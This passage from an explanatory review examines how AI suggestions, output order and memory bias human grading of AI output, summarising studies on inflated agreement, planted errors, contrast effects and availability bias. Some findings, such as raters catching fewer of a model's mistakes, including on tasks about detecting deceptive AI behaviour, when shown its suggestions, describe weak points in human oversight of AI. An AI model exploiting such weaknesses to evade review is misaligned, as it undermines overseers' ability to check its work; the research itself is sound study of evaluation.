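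The real figures were very similar. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 themes was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.44 and 0.79, with the aided workers seeing Llama's suggestions instead. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned about the community. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while workers with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

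Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt, though partly because they had an extra question to answer. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw no suggestions, and they reported understanding the task better.

### Why the annotators agree more

Teams that collect labels often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Agreement also rose here, with the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five workers chose going from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

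Agreement can rise like this with no gain in accuracy. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of cases. Now show both of them the same suggestion, also right 70% of the time, and let each adopt it half the time at random. Each is still right 70% of the time. But in a quarter of cases both have copied the same answer, so they agree

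0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.58 = 69%

of the time. If the suggestion is right only 60% of the time, agreement still rises, to about 67%, while each annotator's accuracy falls to 65%. A majority vote among five annotators does little about mistakes that they copied from the same source.

### Experts, and the trouble with unaided labels

Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but an earlier and much smaller study gives some reason to doubt this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them drew up a list of topics from scratch and ended with 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One of these was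 policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it rarely came up.

The experts then assigned topics to the paragraphs of four new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview unaided and corrected GPT-4's labels on another. GPT-4 had an average precision of 44% and recall of 58% when measured against the unaided labels, and 71% and 80% when measured against the corrected ones. Its F1 rose from roughly 0.50 to 0.75, an increase similar to the inflation among crowd workers. The experts also worked more than twice as fast when they started from GPT-4's labels.

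Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the effect, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs per condition as separate evidence, even though they came from only four people. Those four differed widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 without its labels to 0.84 with them, while another's rose from 0.60 to 0.62. The interviews also differed, so we can't tell from this study how strongly a typical expert responds.

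Both studies also treat the unaided labels as the standard, but those labels have faults too. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled over 10,000 texts for attributes of the speaker, and an expert later reviewed a set of disputed cases. In that set, the original labels were rarely wrong, but for most attributes they often missed about half of the texts that had the attribute. Annotators make more errors on disputed cases than on typical ones. Still, people who label thousands of items clearly overlook things, and a suggestion can remind them. Some of the themes that Schroeder's workers added may well have been present in the excerpts. If so, GPT-4's score of 0.47 is too low and its 0.79 is too high, and the experiment doesn't show where between them the correct score lies.

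### Gains and losses that cancel

Items with known answers avoid this problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) used 3,957 such items and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deceptive AI behaviour and recognising unsafe plans. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each.

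Let A = 1 when the model's own answer is right and A = 0 when it is wrong, and let H = 1 when the human verdict is right. Shi and colleagues split human accuracy in two:

q₀ = P(H = 1 | A = 0), the accuracy on items the model gets wrong

q₁ = P(H = 1 | A = 1), the accuracy on items the model gets right.

Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong:

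P(H = 1) = P(A = 1) × q₁ + P(A = 0) × q₀.

With Sonnet's candidates on screen, q₀ fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss of 16.1 points, while q₁ rose by 7.3 points, from about 76% to 84%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the change in overall accuracy was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

With the help, human accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of items on which they were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

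These figures also give a rough idea of the inflation. If every item had only two possible answers, any two wrong answers to the same item would match. Sonnet would then score about 72% against the unaided verdicts and 82% against the aided ones, although its true accuracy was 65%. Many items had more than two answers, so the real scores would be lower.

A second kind of help, based on Google's Gemini model, split each task into parts and filled in the ones the model was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about cultures, the system pre-filled 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly checking Gemini's work.

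Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that raters were randomly assigned. The raters came from an online platform's pool of people who do AI-related tasks and were not experts in the subjects they judged. Overall averages also depend heavily on the mix of tasks. On 300 factual questions, accuracy with Sonnet's candidates was 26.3 points lower, which alone lowers the overall average by two points. The assistant had no web search for those questions, unlike the version of Sonnet whose answers defined which items the model got right.

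When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a lie-detection task, and 16% did on a task about conversations. Picking at random from three candidates would have found it at least a third of the time. This is hard to explain as a simple pull towards a visible answer, and the raters couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's favourite. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for its favourite were more persuasive, or the features that misled Sonnet also misled the raters.

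### Planted errors in front of teachers

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts, all graduates who had taught before, to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated alone, then saw an AI judge's score and reasoning for each quality, recorded how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

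The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. They could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent, but needed strong evidence before objecting. Only a clear statement of disagreement counted as a catch, and neutral answers counted as misses, so the experts may look more lenient than they were. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

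The experts seldom changed their ratings. They revised 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound, and Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But in this design it was often correct not to act, because the experts had already given their own rating and had no reason to change it if they recognised that the AI's score was false. Of the revisions that followed a planted error, 17% went towards the false score and away from the reference, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings with a planted error. The result is more reassuring about experts who have already given their own answer than about reviewers who see the AI's draft first.

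*EduPanel* also reports an inflated score. A researcher set the main reference ratings after reading both the experts' opinions and the AI's comments. The judge, which ran on Gemini, differed from those ratings by 0.55 points on average, while a version that ran on a GPT model differed by 1.00. When compared with the experts' unaided ratings, the Gemini version was off by 0.85 and the GPT version by 0.87. Gemini's advantage therefore almost disappears when the reference contains none of its input, as happened with the two parsers.

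Some of Gemini's lead may be deserved, though. The narrator of a video on cell division put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and Gemini flagged the error, which all 12 experts had missed. A reference made without the AI's comments would miss it too.

### Where AI drafts helped

In other studies, starting from AI output helped reviewers more than it hurt them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had 21 professional translators mark the errors in English-to-German translations and score each one. GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. To test for automation bias, which would lead reviewers to miss errors the AI hadn't marked, the researchers damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. Translators who started from GPT-4's marks still marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators who worked without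 AI. They also edited as much at the end of the job as at the start, and accepted fewer of the AI's marks just after a damaged passage (73%) than just before one (84%).

This is fair evidence that the translators kept reading. But the damage was crude, such as squirrels appearing in a sentence about a meeting, so it is weaker evidence about subtle errors. The final scores were less favourable. Translators with AI marks gave the intact version the higher score in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without. The number of marked errors also more than tripled, from 0.45 to 1.63 per passage, which is close to the AI's own 1.51. The translators may have found real errors with the AI's help or accepted trivial ones.

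In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked 18 professional translators to review existing error marks without knowing who had made them. The reviewers left about 48% of an AI's marks unchanged, compared with 62–67% of another translator's and over 80% of their own. Their final marks agreed better with a set of reference marks when they had started from the AI's. Only people had worked on the reference marks, so these can't have been biased towards the AI, which therefore seems to have made the reviewers more accurate. Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks among a translator's genuine ones. On average, reviewers kept 13% of the false marks in Chinese-to-English and 25% in English-to-German, but one reviewer kept 79%, so a low average doesn't rule out a few people who approve nearly everything.

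The largest benefit came from a legal task. An American court can grant a plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the lawsuit, but it must first check that the paperwork is in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave a verdict on each legal requirement and linked to the supporting passage in the file. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. When judging whether the evidence supported the amount owed, they were 95% accurate, compared with 86% for students without the assistant, and made 62% fewer errors.

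Most of these gains came from fewer false alarms. On the amount owed, assisted students caught 12 of 14 defective cases and unassisted students caught 11, but 57% of the assisted students' objections were right, compared with 30% for the unassisted students. Assisted students also showed some over-reliance, accepting a few wrong recommendations on most requirements where unassisted students had judged the case correctly.

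These results probably differ from the worrying ones because the output was easy to check. A student can click on a quotation and see whether the date of the last payment is there, and a translator can reread one sentence, but nobody can look up whether a remark about vaccines expresses mistrust. Expertise alone does not explain the difference, since Choi's policy experts knew their field and the law students were new to debt cases.

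The assistant's accuracy also matters. The legal assistant was right on 87–98% of judgments, depending on the requirement, and beat the unaided students on every one. If the shifts that Shi and colleagues found, 7.3 points up and 16.1 points down, had occurred with a model that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would have risen by about 5 points instead of falling by 0.8. With those shifts, reviewers' labels improve on average when the model is right more than 69% of the time, even though the reviewers become just as bad at catching its mistakes.

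Labels that are better on average can still favour the model that drafted them. In the translation study, a GPT-4 translation system ranked first in both the AI-assisted translators' scores and GPT-4's own error marks. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model, and advise against using their method to test automatic graders. They suggest drafting with two different models, but the experiment with the two parsers indicates that models with similar output would keep part of the advantage.

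## How earlier outputs change the rating of later ones

A grader's earlier judgments can affect later ones even when the grader never sees an AI's suggested score. Graders usually see outputs one after another, often dozens in a session, and read each with the earlier ones in mind.

### Contrast, assimilation and drift

Earlier outputs can push a score away from their own level (contrast) or pull it towards that level (assimilation). A simple model covers both:

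score = worth + b × (worth of the previous output − average worth).

Here "worth" is the score an output deserves. A negative b means contrast and a positive b means assimilation. Suppose outputs are worth 6 out of 10 on average, and b is −0.2. If an output worth 6 follows one worth 9, which is 3 points above average, it gets 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. After an output worth 3, it would get 6.6.

How much harm the contrast effect does depends on the order in which graders see the outputs. If a test always shows system B's answers right after answers worth 9 from system A, B loses 0.6 points every time, and adding graders doesn't help because they all see the same order. If each grader gets a separate random order, B's answers follow strong and weak answers equally often, so B loses nothing on average and the contrast effect only adds noise. If the outputs' worth has a standard deviation of 2 points,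 that noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points for one grader and 0.1 points for the average of 16.

Drift is a change over a session in how a rater uses the scale. A rater might give the same answer a 7 in the first hour and a 6 in the third, regardless of which output came just before it. Tiredness can cause drift, but so can learning what good and bad outputs look like.

### Learning the scale while using it

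Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this learning with a task so easy that any errors would come from the sequence. They showed 240 crowd workers five circles of clearly different sizes, one at a time. The workers said where each circle ranked in size among the five, using ten bands from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could not change earlier answers. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

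The average scores of the five circles were close together at the start of the sequence and spread apart later. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Workers probably kept to the middle of the scale at first because more extreme circles might follow. Appearing early therefore raises a poor item's score and lowers a good one's. Even among circles shown first, larger ones got higher scores, perhaps because the instructions had shown some shapes and the screen limited how big a circle could be.

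In a second experiment, 50 workers rated ten circles, and the last five were the same large circles for everyone. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, compared with 6.78 from those who had started with the same five large circles.

Correct answers would have produced a gap of about this size, so it need not reflect a strong contrast effect. Workers ranked each circle within their own set of ten. Large circles that follow five small ones belong in the top half of the scale, where the average band is 8, while the average band for a set of ten large circles is 5.5. Perfect answers would therefore have produced a gap of 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.2 that Wang and Pananjady observed. The group that saw only large circles shows an order effect more clearly. These workers scored the five circles 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the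 second time, moving towards the correct 5.5 as they learned the range.

### A model of position and a correction for it

Wang and Pananjady assume that a rater compares each item only with those already seen. Let r be the rank of the t-th item among the first t, where 1 is the worst. On a scale from 0 to 1,

score = r / (t + 1) + noise.

The first item gets about 1/2 whatever its quality, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second gets about 1/3 or 2/3, and scores near 0 or 1 become possible only later. If every order is equally likely, r / (t + 1), where r is the item's rank among the t items seen so far, is also the estimate of its relative rank in the full set with the smallest average squared error. So in this model, careful raters who can't revise their scores produce the position effect by rating as accurately as possible.

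Their scores can still put items in the wrong order. Suppose a grader sees five outputs in the order A to E. A is the worst, E is the second worst, and B, C and D are each better than the one before. A gets about 1/2 because it comes first, while E gets about 2/6 because it beats only one of the four outputs before it. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers circles in this pattern. At the end, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that didn't match.

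The correction works back from each score to a rank:

1. Take the outputs in the order in which the rater saw them.
2. For the t-th output, find the whole number r, from 1 to t, that brings r / (t + 1) closest to the score.
3. Insert the output at place r in the list of earlier outputs, counting from the worst.
4. After the last output, read the ranking off the list.

The table applies these steps to the five outputs, with some noise in the scores.

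| Output | Score | Closest value of r / (t + 1) | List so far, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1/2 | A |
| B | 0.70 | 2/3 | A, B |
| C | 0.72 | 3/4 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.83 | 4/5 | A, B, C, D |
| E | 0.36 | 2/6 | A, E, B, C, D |

The raw scores rank E below A, and the correction puts them in the right order.

Experienced raters already know something about the range, so Wang and Pananjady treat prior experience as n₀ items seen before the session and replace t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. The larger n₀ is, the less the method changes the ranking, so it would change very little for an expert who has graded hundreds of similar outputs.

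The correction had mixed results on real scores. On the data from all 120 orders, the raw scores were already nearly right, so the correction made the ranking worse, especially when it assumed little prior knowledge. It did better than the raw scores in the experiment with ten circles when n₀ was 5 or 10, and in the experiment where the first and last circles were easy to confuse. Wang and Pananjady suggest using it to flag cases for a second look rather than to replace the scores. It also produces only a ranking, so it can't be used to judge whether an output is good enough to accept.

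### Calibration or bias?

When raters do a relative task like ranking circles, learning the range of quality is largely calibration rather than bias. Their later scores are better informed, and the error is mostly in the early ones. Calibration is a less convincing explanation when the scale is absolute, for example when a rubric defines what earns a 4. Ten excellent answers in a row are no reason to mark the eleventh more harshly, unless reading them made the grader realize they had misread the rubric. Even sensible learning distorts a comparison if one system's outputs mostly come early and another's mostly come late.

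Randomising the order of outputs makes it possible to tell learning from contrast. The quality of the previous output is then unrelated to the quality of the current one, so on average any effect of the previous output on the score comes from the rater. If the rater is only learning the range of quality, that effect should shrink as the session goes on. In Wang and Pananjady's model, whether the previous output was better or worse than the current one changes the score of the t-th output by 1 / (t + 1) of the scale. On a ten-point scale, that is 2.5 points for the third output but only 0.2 points for the fiftieth. If an excellent output still lowers the next score by half a point or more after fifty outputs, learning is an unlikely explanation.

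### Order effects in labelling tasks

Much of the evidence on order effects comes from search engines, whose developers pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, found that judges who first saw many highly relevant documents rated later ones lower, while those who started with poor documents rated later ones higher. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) explains that the effect is called "threshold priming" because the quality of earlier documents is thought to serve as a threshold for later ones.

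In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same documents in different sets. They called a document relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents were random picks or ones a classifier was unsure about, but only 42% of the time when the surrounding documents were ones the classifier considered relevant. If graders of AI output behave similarly, someone grading a batch from one strong system will be stricter than someone grading a mixed batch.

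Raters sometimes notice that earlier texts affect how they rate later ones. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts asked annotators to rate how subjective 1,000 texts were. One annotator said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row might have made them look for signs of objectivity, and that they then rated the next texts as more objective. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a contrast effect well.

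A single preceding document seems to affect a rating differently from a long run of documents. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, recruited 220 professional relevance assessors. Some rated a document with nothing before it, while others first rated another document for the same query. After labelling a document "good" or "perfect", assessors tended to give the next one the same label (assimilation). After a "bad" document, they were less likely to say "bad" again (contrast). Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that a long run changes the assessor's general standard, while a single relevant document leads the assessor to expect the next to be similar.

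Some of the assimilation may reflect leniency, because the comparison groups assessors by the label they gave the first document. A lenient assessor would rate both documents highly even if the first had no influence on the second. Differences in leniency can't explain the result after "bad" documents, though, since a strict assessor would tend to call both documents bad.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for order effects in several existing data sets labelled by crowd workers. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label, while adjusting for a reference label. In a task about which of two events happened first, workers tended to alternate between answers. Among reasonably accurate workers, the odds of answering "true" were about 0.57 times as high after a "true" as after a "false", so a worker with a 50% chance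 of saying "true" after a "false" would have a 36% chance after a "true". This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end.

Mathur and colleagues found no reliable carry-over between ratings of the emotions in news headlines once they had excluded workers who agreed poorly with experts. Workers gave six other ratings between successive ratings of the same emotion, which may have prevented any carry-over.

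The data on machine translation are the most relevant to AI output. Workers rated 100 translations in a row on a 100-point slider. Among good workers, the previous score had a small effect on the next: an increase of one standard deviation raised it by 0.03 standard deviations. This effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of the sequence to 0.015 in the last third, so workers seem to have got used to the scale. The effect was 0.19 among workers whose ratings had failed quality checks.

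Mathur and colleagues also found that translations following a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those following a poorly rated one, several times the gap expected from a pull of 0.03. The true effect probably lies between these figures. The 0.03 is likely too low because its reference scores are averages from workers who saw the translations in the same order, so they already contain part of any shared order effect. The 0.18 doesn't adjust for the quality of the translations, which may have differed by chance. With 15 workers the gap was still 0.12, as expected when everyone sees the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, and point out that someone could lower a rival system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation.

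Most of the evidence on experts comes from other fields. Wang and Pananjady cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average, and Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of the gambler's fallacy in asylum judges and loan officers. Shokouhi's assessors were professionals, but they judged web pages. None of these studies measured how the order of AI outputs affects specialists' ratings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

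### When an earlier score stays on screen

Graders sometimes have a scored example in front of them throughout the task. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowd workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some also saw a standard reply with a score of 100. Those workers gave an average rating of 72.9, compared with 58.9 from workers who didn't see it. When each quality had its own screen, the averages were 69.0 with the standard reply and 61.3 without it.

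Santhanam and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, but workers could use any numbers they liked, and those who didn't see the standard reply had no way to know what 100 meant. Part of the difference may arise because the standard reply gave workers a shared unit, which would also help explain why those who saw it mostly agreed more with each other. The experiment kept the standard reply fixed, so it doesn't show how one chatbot reply affects the rating of the next.

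Earlier scores also affect AI judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores with the note, by up to 0.71 points. In the models that the researchers examined more closely, the size of the earlier score within that range made little difference. These models may have reacted more to the text having failed before than to the number itself.

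### One at a time or side by side

Showing several outputs on one screen can keep drift in a grader's scores from distorting a comparison. Suppose a grader's scores fall by half a point between the first hour and the third. If the grader scores system A early and system B late, B looks half a point worse than it is. Scoring both on the same screen means the drop affects them equally, so the difference between their scores stays the same.

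Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with professional translators in *Contrastive ESA*, so their study is the best evidence here on experts who rate mostly machine output. The translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one human, and scored each from 0 to 100. They saw one to four translations of the same text at a time and could go back to change earlier scores. The table includes the average scores of a strong system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the weakest, Laniqo.

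| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Average gap between two raters | Gemini's score | Laniqo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 80.4 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 85.4 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 82.5 | 66.0 |

Raters took 31% less time per passage with three translations on screen than with one, and they agreed with each other most when they saw three. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend showing three. They did not measure drift directly, so the better agreement may have other causes, such as a shared view of what a good translation of that text looks like.

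The other columns show that raters marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so they may have saved some of the time by reading less carefully. The display also narrowed the gap between the two systems, from 22 points to between 16 and 19. Scores on the same screen differed by 13–15 points on average, compared with 18–20 points for scores on different screens. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but assimilation between neighbouring translations would produce the same pattern. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a known correct score for each translation.

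Zouhar and colleagues found a small contrast effect. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it shared the screen with stronger ones, with estimates from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on the number of translations and the method. Most systems were further apart than that, but the top two were within a point of each other under every display. The translations on each screen were chosen at random, so in a large enough sample each system appears beside strong and weak systems about equally often. That balance is lost when a developer compares a new system's side-by-side scores with those an older system received beside weaker systems.

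## Availability: judging a system by the examples that come to mind

A grader scoring a single output can see it on screen, but a reviewer who has to say how often a system fails, or whether it is ready for release, must look back over many outputs. Unless somebody has kept a count, the reviewer answers from memory.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names and then said which sex had appeared more often. When the women on the list were more famous than the men, most people said there had been more women, although there had been slightly fewer.

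### From 8 failures in 200 to an estimate of 50%

Suppose an expert has reviewed 200 outputs from an AI system and 8 were faulty, a failure rate of 4%. When a colleague asks how reliable the system is, the expert recalls ten striking outputs, five of them failures, and estimates a failure rate near 50%.

The expert has remembered 5 of the 8 failures (62.5%) but only 5 of the 192 sound outputs (2.6%), so a failure was 24 times as likely to come to mind. In general,

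odds of failure among recalled outputs = true odds × (chance of recalling a failure / chance of recalling a success).

Here the true odds are 8 to 192, or 1 to 24. Multiplying by 24 gives even odds, which is the expert's 50%.

Memorable successes produce the opposite error. Suppose a second system fails on 60 of 200 outputs, or 30%. Most of its failures are dull, such as a missing reference, but a few of its successes are spectacular. An expert who recalls nine successes and one failure would put the failure rate at 10%, because a failure was about a quarter as likely to come to mind as a success.

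Few experts would estimate this crudely, and many would sense that 50% can't be right for a system they use every day. But careful reviewing would not prevent the error, because the expert may have judged all 200 outputs correctly as they came in and still misjudge the system afterwards.

### Effects that look similar

Availability is easily confused with the contrast effect because a recent failure is easy to recall. The difference is that availability distorts an expert's belief about how often the system fails, while a contrast effect can occur without any such belief.

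Availability leads people to misjudge how common something is, whereas in base-rate neglect they know how common it is but ignore this when judging a single case. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches. Some believed the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. The odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the first group, but both groups gave essentially the same answers. A reviewer who knows that a system fails only 4% of the time makes the same mistake by calling an odd-looking answer "probably wrong" without taking that rate into account.

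Reasonable learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. An expert should think less of a system after seeing it fail, by an amount that depends on how many outputs they have already seen. After 8 failures in 200 outputs, one more failure raises the observed failure rate from 4% to about 4.5%. After 1 failure in 20, one more raises it from 5% to about 9.5%. A single error can therefore reasonably change a newcomer's opinion much more than a veteran's. This makes experiments difficult to interpret, because seeing an error gives people evidence about the system as well as an example to recall.

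### Doctors and the cases they have just seen

Medical researchers have come closer to separating the two, because they can choose an earlier case that has no bearing on the later one. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues asked 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) at a Rotterdam hospital to evaluate the diagnoses of six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different diagnosis.

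Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong, twice as often for the lookalikes. Availability would predict both results. But first-year residents did better on the lookalikes, scoring 2.03 on them and 1.42 on the others. Across all 36 residents, the average scores were nearly identical, at 1.79 for the lookalikes and 1.81 for the others. Perhaps the first-years had not yet seen enough patients to diagnose by resemblance. But each group had only 18 people and the p-values were not far below 0.05, so chance may have contributed to both patterns.

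*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* reports an experiment that gives clearer support. In it, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Their average accuracy was 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. Reading the entry gave them no good reason to expect the disease it described more often. But it may have taught them something about the symptoms, so even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

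Knowing how to tell similar diseases apart seems to protect doctors from availability bias. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, reports a trial with 91 residents in Brazil, some of whom had practised distinguishing between a group of similar diseases. After all the residents had seen one case of a disease, those without that practice were twice as likely as the others to misdiagnose a similar-looking case as that disease.

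These experiments used test cases, but *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) looked for the effect in hospital records. The records covered 7,370 emergency physicians at American veterans' hospitals and 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can cause shortness of breath, and the physicians tested for one in 9.0% of visits on average. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, that physician's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

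One patient's clot is almost no evidence of whether the next patient has one, and Ly found no significant change in the kinds of patients the physicians saw. The rise was also specific to embolisms. Physicians who had diagnosed one did not order significantly more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, and those who had diagnosed a collapsed lung did not test more for embolisms.

Ly found no significant rise after the first ten days and concluded that the effect does not persist, but some of the increase probably lasted longer. Testing was 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after a diagnosis than over the 60 days before. A rise of 1.4 points that lasted only ten days would average out to about 0.2 points over the same period. The two comparisons use different baselines, so this inference is uncertain.

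Ly also could not tell whether the extra tests were unnecessary or made up for too little testing before. The study is good evidence that a recent case changes what experienced doctors do, but it can't show that their judgment got worse.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence on machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five experiments, students and online workers made forecasts and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. None of the experiments tested experts.

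In the largest experiment, 1,036 online workers estimated how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. Some first saw ten of the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers. According to counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, 57% of the workers who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The model typically missed by about four ranks and the workers by about eight, so those who turned it down usually lost money.

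Availability does not seem to explain this. If people had remembered a few striking errors more easily than the model's successes, those who had seen it perform should have overestimated how often it failed, but mostly they did not.

| What participants estimated | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen the model's forecasts | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's forecasts of student success within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | about 18% |
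| States the model would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 5.8 | about 4.3 |

In the first two rows, people initially expected far too much of the model, and seeing its errors brought them closer to the truth. The third row fits availability better because the average guess moved slightly away from the truth. However, the difference from people who had seen nothing was not statistically significant.

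The harmful mistake seems to be in how participants compared the model with a person. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human ones, and most people with equal confidence in both chose the human. They may also have given the model's errors more weight than its successes, which would be closer to loss aversion than to availability.

Later researchers have replicated the drop in the airline task, but *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human's grew. People who learn sensibly from evidence would behave the same way.

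Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

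Errors reduced reliance, but by less than the tool's record would justify. A participant who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, however, so they may have expected a different success rate. They also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they had little need to rely on memory.

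Survey results in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also fit poorly with a simple availability account, which would suggest that remembering a failure makes people more wary. Participants made 365 ratings of possible AI agent failures, 187 of them for failures they had experienced themselves. They rated those failures as less severe than the others and were more willing to delegate work in future. But people probably run into mild failures more often than serious ones, and anyone who stopped using agents after a bad failure may be missing from the sample.

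Participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) tended to judge failures in how people use AI as most likely. The study suggests news coverage as a possible reason, because these failures are also reported most often. However, the failures participants most often came up with on their own were in how developers build and evaluate AI. If they had judged likelihood by what came to mind, they should have rated those failures most likely. The design of the scenarios may explain part of the mismatch.

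### Inferring ability from easy and hard tasks

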